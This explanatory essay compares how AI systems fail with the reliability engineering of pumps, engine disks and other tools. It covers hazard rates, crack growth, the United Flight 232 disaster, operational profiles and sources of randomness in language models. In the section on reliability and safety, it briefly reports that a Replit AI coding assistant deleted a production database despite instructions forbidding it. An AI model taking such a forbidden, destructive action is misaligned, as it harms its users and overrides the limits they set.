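# Unpredictable failure in AI systems compared with the reliability engineering of conventional tools

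## What do engineers mean by reliability, and what is a learned system?

Reliability engineering is the study of how often products fail and how to make them fail less often. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces its mathematics to the nineteenth century, when marine and life insurers needed to set profitable rates. Engineers have since applied it to pumps, memory chips, bridges and nuclear plants. More recently they have turned to artificial intelligence (AI), where a product's behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

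A popular view holds that conventional tools and AI systems fail in different ways. On this view, conventional tools wear out or crack, and a competent inspector can see it coming, whereas AI systems fail at random. An AI system handles thousands of requests correctly, then gets an easy one badly wrong, although nothing about it has visibly changed. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows and become more common with fatigue, while large language models err at "seemingly random times" and sound just as confident when they are wrong. They compare AI with people rather than tools, but they describe AI failure in the same way. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly states that AI systems often perform impressively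 on average but can still fail unexpectedly in any specific instance. It cites John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, who called machine learning "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

The view bundles together three assertions:

1. AI failures are random.
2. They come without warning.
3. Nobody has the tools to predict them, or to put a ceiling on how often they happen.

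Any one of these could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time or at random. Suppose one system always fails on the same 10 tasks out of 100, while another fails one time in ten on every task. Both score 90%, but a user who knows which ten tasks the first system fails on can avoid giving it those tasks. This isn't possible with the second system, because it may fail on any task.

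Whether a failure came with warning depends on what someone could have measured beforehand. In a steel part that might be a crack, and in an AI system it might be a drop in stated confidence or an input unlike anything in the training data.

*Tutorial* (2019), an introduction to safe and reliable machine learning, said that the field lacked a framework for reasoning about failures, unlike the disciplines behind bridges and nuclear power plants. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the established methods give a usable foundation for AI, though they also call for new measurements and safeguards. Randomness does not settle whether these methods apply to AI. Insurers, for example, price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down next year.

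### Faults, failures and the reliability function

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) strongly influenced the vocabulary of failure in computing. It distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people tend to treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error.

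If a billing program mishandles 29 February, that fault can lie dormant for four years. When the date arrives, the fault becomes active and puts a wrong value in memory, which is the error. A failure occurs if the customer then receives a wrong bill, but not if another part of the program corrects the value first. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. This matters a good deal for AI, where often nobody could write a complete specification.

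Electropedia (2015), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval may be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, and the conditions include stress, environment and maintenance. Calling a pump "99% reliable" therefore has no clear meaning without a time interval and a load. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies the same definition to AI systems, taking it word for word from an international standard.

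Electropedia defines the reliability function $R(t)$ as the probability that an item performs as required from time 0 to time $t$, usually on the assumption that it worked at the start. If $F(t)$ is the probability that the item has failed by time $t$, then $R(t) = 1 - F(t)$.

The *hazard rate* $h(t)$ describes the risk at one moment for items that have lasted that long. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed now and not the average for the trip. Written out, as in IEEE's *Hazard Function*,

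$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)} = \frac{f(t)}{R(t)},$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability density of the failure time. The division by $R(t)$ restricts the calculation to survivors. In practice an engineer can estimate the rate by counting. If 1,000 units reach the start of a 720-hour month and 72 of them fail during it, the estimate is 72/(1,000 × 720), or 1 in 10,000 per hour.

The hazard rate and the reliability function contain the same information. Since $f(t)$ is the rate at which $R(t)$ falls, $h(t)$ equals $-\frac{d}{dt}\ln R(t)$. Integrating from 0, where $R(0) = 1$, gives

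$$R(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

When the hazard is a constant $\lambda$, the integral is $\lambda t$ and the formula simplifies to $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, the form given in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter on ageing equipment. With a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the chance of surviving 1,000 hours is $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%.

The same integral applies when the hazard rises with age. NIST gives the example of an automotive fuel pump whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. Weibull distributions are a flexible family of curves that engineers use for lifetimes. The integral is then $(t/8{,}000)^{1.5}$. A pump that runs 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours after five years, and the formula gives about a 30% chance that it has failed by then.

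Data sheets often quote a single figure instead. For repairable equipment, this is the *mean time between failures*, which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. For non-repairable items, the matching figure is the mean time to failure. At a constant rate $\lambda$ the mean is $1/\lambda$, so the example above has a mean of 10,000 hours. Only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of such units last that long, so the mean is not a promised lifetime, though it is easy to misread as one.

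The mean also doesn't show how predictable failures are, which matters most here. Knowing the mean is not enough to recover $R(t)$ or $h(t)$ (Maghsoodloo, lecture notes, Auburn University). A different part that never fails before 9,000 hours and always fails by 11,000 can have exactly the same mean of 10,000 hours, yet a maintenance crew could replace every one at 8,500 hours and never see a failure. No replacement schedule would help with the constant-hazard part, because a new unit is no safer than an old one.

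Hours suit a pump. They suit an airbag rather badly, since it does nothing until someone needs it. For equipment that acts on request, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the next request ends in failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over possible requests $x$:

$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_x P(x)\,O(x).$$

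Here $P(x)$ is the frequency of request $x$ in a particular use (the operational profile), and $O(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. In IEC 61508, the IEC's functional-safety standard, the term applies only to safety equipment, but for an AI service it makes sense to count any failure of the required service.

If requests are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 requests succeeds 90.5% of the time, and a run of 5,000 succeeds 61% of the time. So a small, constant failure probability would produce thousands of successes followed by one failure, and that pattern alone is not evidence that anything changed.

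### The bathtub curve

When engineers plot the hazard rate of a large population against age, the graph often looks like the side view of a bathtub. NIST reports that this shape has appeared repeatedly over many years in many kinds of mechanical and electronic products, and describes three phases of the curve.

In the early phase, the failure rate starts high and drops quickly, typically over a few weeks to a few months. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes this to manufacturing defects, assembly errors and bad material, which cause weak units to fail soon and leave the population. The rate then stays flat for a long time and finally climbs in the wear-out phase, as fatigue (the growth of cracks under repeated loading), corrosion and other damage accumulate.

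Conventional tools fail less predictably during the flat stretch than the popular view suggests. IEEE describes failures there as random, caused by external stresses and unanticipated events rather than internal degradation. When the hazard is constant, a unit's age doesn't help predict when it will fail. A unit that has already run 5,000 hours has the same 90.5% chance of lasting another 1,000 as a new one. According to NIST, most systems spend most of their lives in this phase.

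Even when a population of tools fails at a constant rate, a particular unit can show visible damage from wear shortly before it breaks, and inspectors rely on such damage. But the claim that tools show warning signs before they fail and AI does not compares the wear-out phase of one product with the whole life of another. Engineers can also estimate the failure rate in the constant-rate phase, even though the failures in it are random.

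### What a learned system is

A conventional program consists of instructions that someone wrote, whereas a *learned system* is a calculation with many adjustable values, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from examples.

Suppose a developer wants software that tells dogs from bears in photographs. The developer collects photographs and labels each one correctly, but never writes down what a bear looks like. The training procedure starts with arbitrary parameters, uses them to calculate an output for each photograph in a batch, and measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeats the process many times. Afterwards the developer runs the system on photographs held back from training and counts the mistakes.

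The data therefore serve as a specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and the specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers have to assume that when an input falls between two training examples, the right output also falls between theirs. The same study describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, that reliance on snow is a fault, which stays dormant as long as there is no snow behind the dogs.

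The share of held-back photographs that the system gets wrong estimates its probability of failure on demand only if those photographs resemble, in kind and in frequency, the ones it will meet in use. A mismatch between the two is called a *distribution shift*, and the National Academies study describes three causes. The training data may cover some conditions poorly, such as stop signs in bad weather. Developers may have trained the system in a simulation that differs from reality. Or the mix of cases may change, which matters because training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases and worse on rare ones. The study mentions medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with very different patients.

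The mix of common and rare cases can greatly change a system's overall error rate. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use a system with identical parameters that errs on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. Its overall error rate is about 2% at the hospital where rare cases make up 5% of patients, and 8.6% at the one where they make up 40%.

### Language models and agents

A *language model* is a learned system that continues text. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

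$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. The *temperature* $T$ controls how varied the draws are. INFORMS's *Why Generative AI Fails* notes that a higher temperature makes responses more creative and variable.

A model asked for the capital of Australia might have only two candidates, "Canberra" and "Sydney", with "Canberra" scoring 3 higher. At a temperature of 1, it would pick "Sydney" 4.7% of the time. The figure is 18% at a temperature of 2 and about 0.2% at 0.5. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the model computes every later token from text that includes it. Two identical requests can therefore end in different answers. For such a system, the $O(x)$ in Zhao's formula lies between 0 and 1 instead of being exactly 0 or 1.

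An *agent* is a language model that takes a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Pan and colleagues say that agents retrieve information, call tools, keep a record of what has happened and change their digital or physical surroundings. Combining these functions makes failures harder to locate. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no component seems to have failed on its own.

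Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. NIST's rule for a system of independent parts that must all work is to multiply their reliabilities. By that rule, if an agent needs 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent cannot recover from a failed step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real steps are rarely independent and agents sometimes catch their own mistakes.

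### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability concerns whether a system does its job, while safety concerns whether anyone comes to serious harm. A chatbot that often garbles the formatting of a table is unreliable but quite safe. A system that fails only once in a million requests may still be too dangerous to use if that failure kills someone.

Papers differ on whether reliability includes safety. Zhao treats the two as separate. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety, in the narrow sense of limits on how bad a failure can be, as one dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. Yet they leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. Their examples of real failures include an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted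 a production database despite instructions forbidding it. As Zhao and the IEC use the term, the deletion is a reliability failure however much damage it did, and the severity of that damage is a safety question.

Security concerns people who want the system to fail. Engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand for requests that arrive with the frequencies of ordinary use, which an attacker need not follow. If a system fails on a request that ordinary users send once in a million times, an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

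## How do engineers foresee wear and fracture?

An aircraft tyre loses a little tread at every landing. Mechanics can measure the loss, and they know roughly how much tread each landing removes and how thin it can safely get. They can therefore inspect tyres on a schedule and remove them well before they fail. This is possible because tread loss is a *damage variable*, a measurable quantity that grows with use and has a known limit. For a metal part, the damage variable might be the length of a crack, but an AI model has no obvious equivalent.

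F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, who wrote an influential 1978 study of airline maintenance, add that the time between the first detectable damage and the failure must also be reasonably consistent. If some cracks took ten years to break a part and others took a day, no practical inspection schedule would catch them all.

### How risk changes with age

Even when engineers can't measure damage directly, they can record the ages at which parts fail. They often fit a Weibull distribution to those ages. Its hazard rate is

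$$h(t) = \frac{\beta}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the scale, the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and $\beta$ is the shape.

When the shape is below 1, the hazard falls with age, as in the early phase of the bathtub curve. With a shape of 0.5, a part's hazard at 10,000 hours is a tenth of its hazard at 100 hours. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard of $1/\eta$, and a shape above 1 gives a rising hazard. NIST's fuel pump, with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours, has a hazard of about 1 in 15,000 per hour at 1,000 hours of use and 1 in 7,500 at 4,000 hours.

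The shape also determines how closely the failures bunch together, and so whether replacing parts at a set age helps. With a scale of 10,000 hours and a shape of 10, about 97% of the parts fail between 7,000 and 12,000 hours, so replacing every part at 7,000 hours would prevent nearly all the failures. With the same scale and a shape of 1, about half the parts fail before 7,000 hours. With a shape below 1, scheduled replacement causes more failures, because a new part is more likely to fail than one that has already survived for some time.

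### Adding up damage

A Weibull curve describes a population of parts. To say something about one particular part, engineers need to know what loads it has carried.

Metal that easily survives a load once may break after carrying it a million times. To find out how many times, testers load identical samples over and over at a fixed stress until they break, then repeat the test at other stresses. The resulting graph of stress against cycles to failure is an *S-N curve*. Real parts carry a mixture of light and heavy loads, and *Miner's rule* combines them:

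$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of cycles the part has had at stress level $i$, and $N_i$ is the number that would break it at that level alone. The rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1.

Suppose a bracket would last 1,000,000 cycles under a light load and 50,000 under a heavy one. After 400,000 light cycles and 20,000 heavy ones, each load has used 0.4 of its life, so the total, $D$, is 0.8. The bracket would last another 200,000 light cycles or 10,000 heavy ones.

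Miner's rule adds up the fractions of a part's fatigue life used at each load level and predicts failure when the total reaches 1. *Mechanical Design Reliability Handbook* (McLinn, 2010) presents it as a simple model with limits. One limit is that the rule ignores the order of the loads, even though a few heavy loads early on can start a crack in metal that light loads then extend. In tests, parts break at totals both below and above 1, so designers leave a margin.

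S-N curves and Weibull fits both need failures, and a well-made part may take decades to fail. *Accelerated life testing* gets round this by raising the load or the temperature until parts fail within weeks, then converting the result to ordinary conditions. For damage that comes from chemical reactions, engineers commonly use the Arrhenius equation:

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

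$A$ is the factor by which the test speeds up ageing, $E_a$ is the energy needed to start the reaction, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If $E_a$ is 0.7 electronvolts, a component that normally runs at 55 °C ages about 78 times faster at 125 °C. A 1,000-hour test is then equivalent to nearly nine years of use.

The conversion works only if the heat speeds up the same process that would cause failures in normal use. If a component fails because its plastic housing softens at 125 °C, the test shows very little about the component's life at 55 °C. McLinn also warns that accelerated testing is difficult for many mechanical materials and systems.

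Nowlan and Heap describe a cruder safeguard for parts whose failure could kill people. Manufacturers test a few samples to find the average life and divide it by a large factor, sometimes 3 or 4. Airlines then scrap every part at that age, called the *safe-life limit*, whatever its condition.

### Predicting how fast a crack grows

An alternative is to accept that a part may contain a crack and work out how long the crack will take to become dangerous. This calculation starts with the *stress intensity range*, a measure of how severely each load cycle strains the metal at the tip of the crack:

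$$\Delta K = Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}.$$

The crack has length $a$, $\Delta\sigma$ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, and $Y$ is a correction for the shape of the part and the crack. *Paris's law* then gives the growth per cycle:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C(\Delta K)^m.$$

Engineers find $C$ and $m$ by growing cracks in samples of the material. A longer crack has a larger $\Delta K$, so it grows faster.

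Take a plate with illustrative values of $C = 10^{-11}$ (for growth in metres and $\Delta K$ in MPa√m), $m = 3$ and $Y = 1$. The stress on it cycles between 0 and 100 MPa. Its toughness, the stress intensity at which it snaps, is 30 MPa√m. The critical crack length is the one at which the peak load just reaches that toughness:

$$a_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{30}{100}\right)^2 = 0.0286 \text{ m, or } 28.6 \text{ mm}.$$

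Integrating Paris's law with $m = 3$ gives the number of cycles a crack needs to grow from length $a_0$ to $a_c$:

$$N = \frac{2}{C\,(Y\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi})^3}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_0}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_c}}\right).$$

A 1 mm crack takes about 920,000 cycles to become critical. Its growth rate rises from less than 2 nanometres per cycle at first to 270 by the end. If inspectors can only find cracks of 5 mm or more, they can't detect it for about the first two-thirds of those cycles, which leaves about 296,000 cycles to find it before it becomes critical.

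Inspecting every 148,000 cycles therefore gives two chances to find the crack. In the worst case, the crack reaches 5 mm just after an inspection. It is about 10 mm long at the next inspection, and the second comes just before the plate breaks. If each inspection misses such a crack one time in ten, and the misses are independent, both inspections miss it one time in a hundred.

However, the schedule is quite sensitive to error. If the real stress range is 120 MPa instead of 100, the crack grows 1.7 times as fast and the critical length drops to about 20 mm. The time from 5 mm to fracture falls to about 147,000 cycles, slightly less than the gap between inspections. A crack could then become detectable and break the plate between one inspection and the next, so engineers use shorter intervals than the basic calculation gives.

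### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a large titanium disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The plane lost all three of the hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*. The systems were meant to back each other up, but debris from the engine damaged all three. The crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*. The plane crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died.

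The disk had a safe-life limit of 18,000 cycles, each a takeoff and landing. According to the official accident report (hosted by the FAA, 2022), the engine's maker, General Electric, had calculated that a disk without defects would run for at least 54,000 cycles before a crack started. The FAA divided this by three to set the limit. But this disk had a defect. Excess nitrogen had made a small patch of the titanium hard and brittle, and investigators found a cavity there about 1.4 mm long and 0.4 mm deep. The ultrasonic inspections during manufacture had missed the flaw.

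A fatigue crack grew from the cavity. Repeated loading leaves fine ridges on the metal as the crack advances, and investigators estimated that the number of ridges roughly matched the number of flights the disk had made. The crack had therefore been growing since early in the disk's life.

United had inspected the disk six times, most recently in April 1988, 760 flights before the accident. Its inspectors coated the disk with a fluorescent fluid that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. The FAA's *UAL findings* (2022), an extract from the investigators' conclusions, states that the disk had a detectable surface crack about half an inch (13 mm) long at the last inspection. The crack was 31 mm long when the disk broke. Chemists later found residue on the crack's surface that matched compounds in the inspection fluid. The inspectors missed the crack even though the fluid had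 apparently got into it.

According to the accident report, United hung each disk for inspection from a sheathed wire that ran through its central hole, the area where this crack had formed. The wire covered part of the surface, so workers had to stop and turn the disk to reach the rest. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was inadequate attention to human limitations in United's inspections, which let the crack go undetected.

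The damage variable in this case was a crack, which had been growing for years. The safe-life calculation failed because it assumed the metal had no defects, and the inspections failed because people missed a crack they could have seen. It is also unsafe to multiply the chances of missing a crack across inspections when each one uses the same awkward set-up.

After the accident, General Electric recalled six other disks that its records linked to the same batch of titanium. One contained a similar brittle patch, though no fatigue crack had grown from it. The FAA required changes to the DC-10's hydraulics so that the crew would keep some control after similar damage, and it sponsored a review of rotating titanium parts in engines. In 2001 it issued guidance asking engine makers to assume that some titanium disks contain hidden flaws and to calculate the risk of fracture on that basis. General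 Electric had already improved the way its suppliers melted titanium, shortly after the metal for the failed disk was made.

Inspectors still miss cracks or misread the signs of them. After a fan hub broke on a Delta Air Lines jet in 1996, the NTSB examined how vigilance drops when inspectors don't expect to find anything. In 2021, a fan blade broke on a Pratt & Whitney PW4000 engine. FlightGlobal reports that a 2016 inspection had picked up faint signs of a problem in that blade, but staff attributed them to camera noise or loose dirt.

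In November 2025 an engine tore away from a UPS cargo plane taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and fifteen people died. Ryan reports in *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation* that fatigue accounted for about 75% of the fracture surface in a broken bearing in the engine mount. Boeing had described four similar failures on other planes in a 2011 letter to airlines. According to WTOP's *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (2026), Boeing had also recommended a closer inspection of the bearings, but UPS never required one. UPS says this was because Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not endanger the flight. The NTSB had not published its final report when WTOP's article appeared in July 2026.

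### Most airline components have no wear-out age

People who say that tools give warning before they fail tend to be thinking of parts like tyres and engine disks. Such parts turned out to be a minority of airline components.

United Airlines had plotted the risk of failure against age for many of its components, and Nowlan and Heap sorted the results into six patterns. Six percent of the components had a clear wear-out age, after which failures became much more common. This includes the 4% that followed the full bathtub curve. Another 5% became steadily more likely to fail, but there was no age at which the risk jumped. The remaining 89% had no wear-out zone.

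Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, notes that engineers now commonly call three of the six curves "age-related" and the other three "random". The label "random" is slightly imprecise, because in one of those three curves, typical of electronics, new units are the most likely to fail.

The figures count types of component without weighting them by importance. Tyres, brake pads, compressor blades and the aircraft's structure do wear out, and they include parts whose failure would be serious. Most of the rest are complex items such as generators and pumps. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread over its whole life.

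In Nowlan and Heap's data on a jet engine used on the Boeing 737, 21 of 50 newly installed engines failed within 2,000 hours, at ages that did not cluster around any value. In a separate dataset, engines with no age limit had about 552 failures per million operating hours. Overhauling every engine that reached 2,000 hours would have cut this to about 416, but it would also have sent some 300 working engines to the workshop, raising total shop visits from 552 to 718. For some other equipment, overhaul increased the failure rate because it brought back the early failures typical of new units. WBDG, a guide to building design and maintenance, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on maximum age would "have little or no effect on the failure rate".

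Age doesn't predict the failures of 89% of components, but their condition sometimes does. One engine in the study had a ring of 24 bolts inside its turbine that tended to break. Mechanics turned the fan slowly by hand and listened for broken bolts rattling. Whatever its age, an engine with three or fewer broken bolts could stay in service, but one with four or more needed an internal inspection within 75 hours.

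Some failures come without useful warning. Nowlan and Heap point out that a fan blade can withstand thousands of hours of normal stress but fail when it hits a single goose. The blade fails because the load on it has changed, and it may have been in perfect condition before the impact.

Brittle materials can break from cracks too small for inspectors to find. In the plate example, the critical crack length is proportional to the square of the toughness. If the toughness were 3 MPa√m, which is typical of a ceramic, instead of 30, the plate would snap under the same load once it had a crack of about 0.3 mm. Inspectors who can only find cracks of 5 mm or longer would not detect it in time. Steel can also become much more brittle in the cold. In electronics, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip with no defect.

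### Managing failures that nobody can foresee

When engineers can't tell which part will fail next, they work with the failure rate of a large number of similar parts.

Nowlan and Heap use regular tests for equipment whose failure nobody would notice until they needed it, such as some emergency devices. Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of 0.5 times per 1,000 hours, and mechanics test it every 500 hours. It certainly works just after a test, but the chance that it still works just before the next one is $e^{-0.25}$, or 78%. On average it is available about 89% of the time, so its probability of failure on demand is about 11%. Testing it every 100 hours would reduce this to roughly 2%. The tests shorten the time that a failed device goes unnoticed, but they don't predict or prevent failures.

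Rates also tell engineers how many spares to keep. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, applies this to proposed data centres in orbit, where a missing part could mean waiting months for a launch. For a one-megawatt cluster, he estimates about 70 repairs a year for parts that fail at random or reach the end of their life. He sizes the stock of spares with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly $k$ failures when the expected number is $\mu$:

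$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

To take made-up numbers, suppose a cluster has 1,000 power converters, each with a 1.2% chance of failing per year, and a supply flight arrives every six months. The operator can't tell which converter will fail next, but should expect six failures between flights and needs twice that many spares, 12, to be 99% sure of having enough. With 10,000 converters, the operator should expect 60 failures and needs fewer than 80 spares for the same assurance, which is only about a third more than the expected number.

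This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a software fault or a power surge can disable hundreds of converters at once, 80 spares would be far too few, even if the average failure rate were the same. Turyshev therefore models such events separately, specifying how often they happen, how much of the cluster they disable and for how long.

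## Are the failures of AI systems random?

IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure*, such as one power converter burning out, comes from physical wear or variation, so engineers can give only the probability that it will happen by a certain time. A *systematic failure*, such as a software fault that disables hundreds of converters at once, comes from a flaw in the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

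The difference matters most when someone tries to repair the system. If a pump's bearing wears out, a new pump of the same design will work for years, but reinstalling a program that miscalculates leap years doesn't help, because the new copy has the same fault. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, quotes the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which describes a systematic failure as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of something comparable, such as the documentation.

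Hardware can also fail systematically. The weakness in the DC-10's hydraulics was part of the design, so replacing worn parts would not have removed it.

Software failures are systematic even when they look random. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same memory and the result depends on which accesses it first. Such a program might crash once in several hundred runs for no apparent reason. But the crash happens whenever the same timing recurs, and only a change to the code will stop it.

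Most failures of learned systems belong in the same category. Their parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the system that treated snow as evidence of a bear will misread the same photograph of a dog every time, as will every copy of it. Language models complicate this slightly because the software around them draws tokens at random, but the model's parameters still determine the probabilities. The model in the earlier example may or may not name Sydney as Australia's capital on a particular run, but its probability of doing so at a temperature of 1 stays at 4.7%.

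### Why a deterministic program needs probability

Zhao gives two reasons to speak of a program's *chance* of failing even if it always fails on the same inputs. The people assessing the program don't know which inputs make it fail (epistemic uncertainty) or which inputs users will send (aleatory uncertainty).

Testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a program accepts a million different requests and fails on 1,000 of them. With enough time, a developer could try them all and list the failures, but would still not know whether a customer will send one of those 1,000 requests tomorrow.

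The formula for the probability of failure on demand, which adds up the frequencies of all the failing requests, deals with both. As with the two hospitals in the earlier example, the result depends heavily on the mix of cases. Take a model that fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 20% of unusual ones. Grouping the requests in this way gives

$$\mathrm{PFD} = 0.001\,P(\text{routine}) + 0.2\,P(\text{unusual}).$$

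Suppose an AI system fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones. For a user who sends 1% unusual requests, the overall failure rate is 0.00099 + 0.002, or about 0.3%. For a user who sends 10%, it is 0.0009 + 0.02, or about 2.1%. The second user's failure rate is about seven times the first's, although both use the same software.

The mix of requests also determines which improvements are worth making. If the developer halves the failure rate on routine requests, the first user sees 17% fewer failures and the second only 2% fewer. Halving the rate on unusual requests would remove a third of the first user's failures and nearly half of the second's, so even the first user, who rarely sends unusual requests, would gain more from that improvement.

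*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to formally define a language model's reliability as $R(n, \pi)$, the probability that it completes the next $n$ tasks without a failure when the tasks come independently from the operational profile $\pi$. This equals the $(1-p)^n$ given earlier, where $p$ is the probability of failure on demand. Over 100 tasks, the first user in the example has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and the second has a 12% chance.

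The definition counts tasks rather than single prompts because prompts within one conversation depend on each other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They exclude agents and very long conversations, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Because language models have no full specification, the figure holds only for a stated definition of failure and method of scoring answers.

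Zhao describes one result from this work, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions came nine to one from the easier set would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. These mixes are illustrative, as were the ones the researchers tried, because nobody had measured what real users ask.

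An operational profile also has to cover how people phrase their requests. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer however the user types "17+25", but a language model may not. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That is a small model from 2023, and the result doesn't show how often formatting causes failures in ordinary use, but it suggests one reason AI failures seem random. Someone who rewords a question slightly and gets a different answer will probably think the model is erratic, even if it would answer each wording the same way every time.

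### Faults that take 5,000 years to appear

A 1984 study by E. N. Adams of IBM shows why a system can't be judged by the number of faults that testers find in it. Adams examined nine large IBM software products. As Zhao recounts, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults come to light only because many machines run the same program. Across 5,000 machines, one such fault would cause about one failure a year.

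Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures per year (100/5,000). Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. Fixes can also introduce new faults, so repairing a very rare one may do more harm than good. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of defects with high failure rates, which people tended to find early in a product's life.

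A long list of strange AI mistakes may likewise describe a system that rarely fails in ordinary use, if the people who compiled it were searching for odd requests that nobody else would send, and a system with a short list may be very unreliable if one of the faults affects a common request. It is also hard to say what counts as one fault in a learned system. The bear detector's reliance on snow could be counted as one fault or as thousands of misread photographs, and the failure rate is the same either way.

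### Where chance enters a language model

Language models do have real sources of variation between runs. The obvious one is the random draw of each token, though developers can make even this repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method for doing so in SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. SGLang adds a number $g_i$ to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

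$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right).$$

When the $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with the same probability as an ordinary random draw. But SGLang calculates the $g_i$ from a starting number, the seed, so the same request with the same seed gives the same "random" choices.

Setting the temperature to zero is a simpler way to remove the random draw, because the software then always picks the token with the highest score. Identical requests should therefore give identical answers, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

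Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of these additions for each token.

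Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers does not depend on which of its many simultaneous calculations finishes first. When researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time. Many people had assumed otherwise and blamed the GPUs that run AI models for variation in the models' output.

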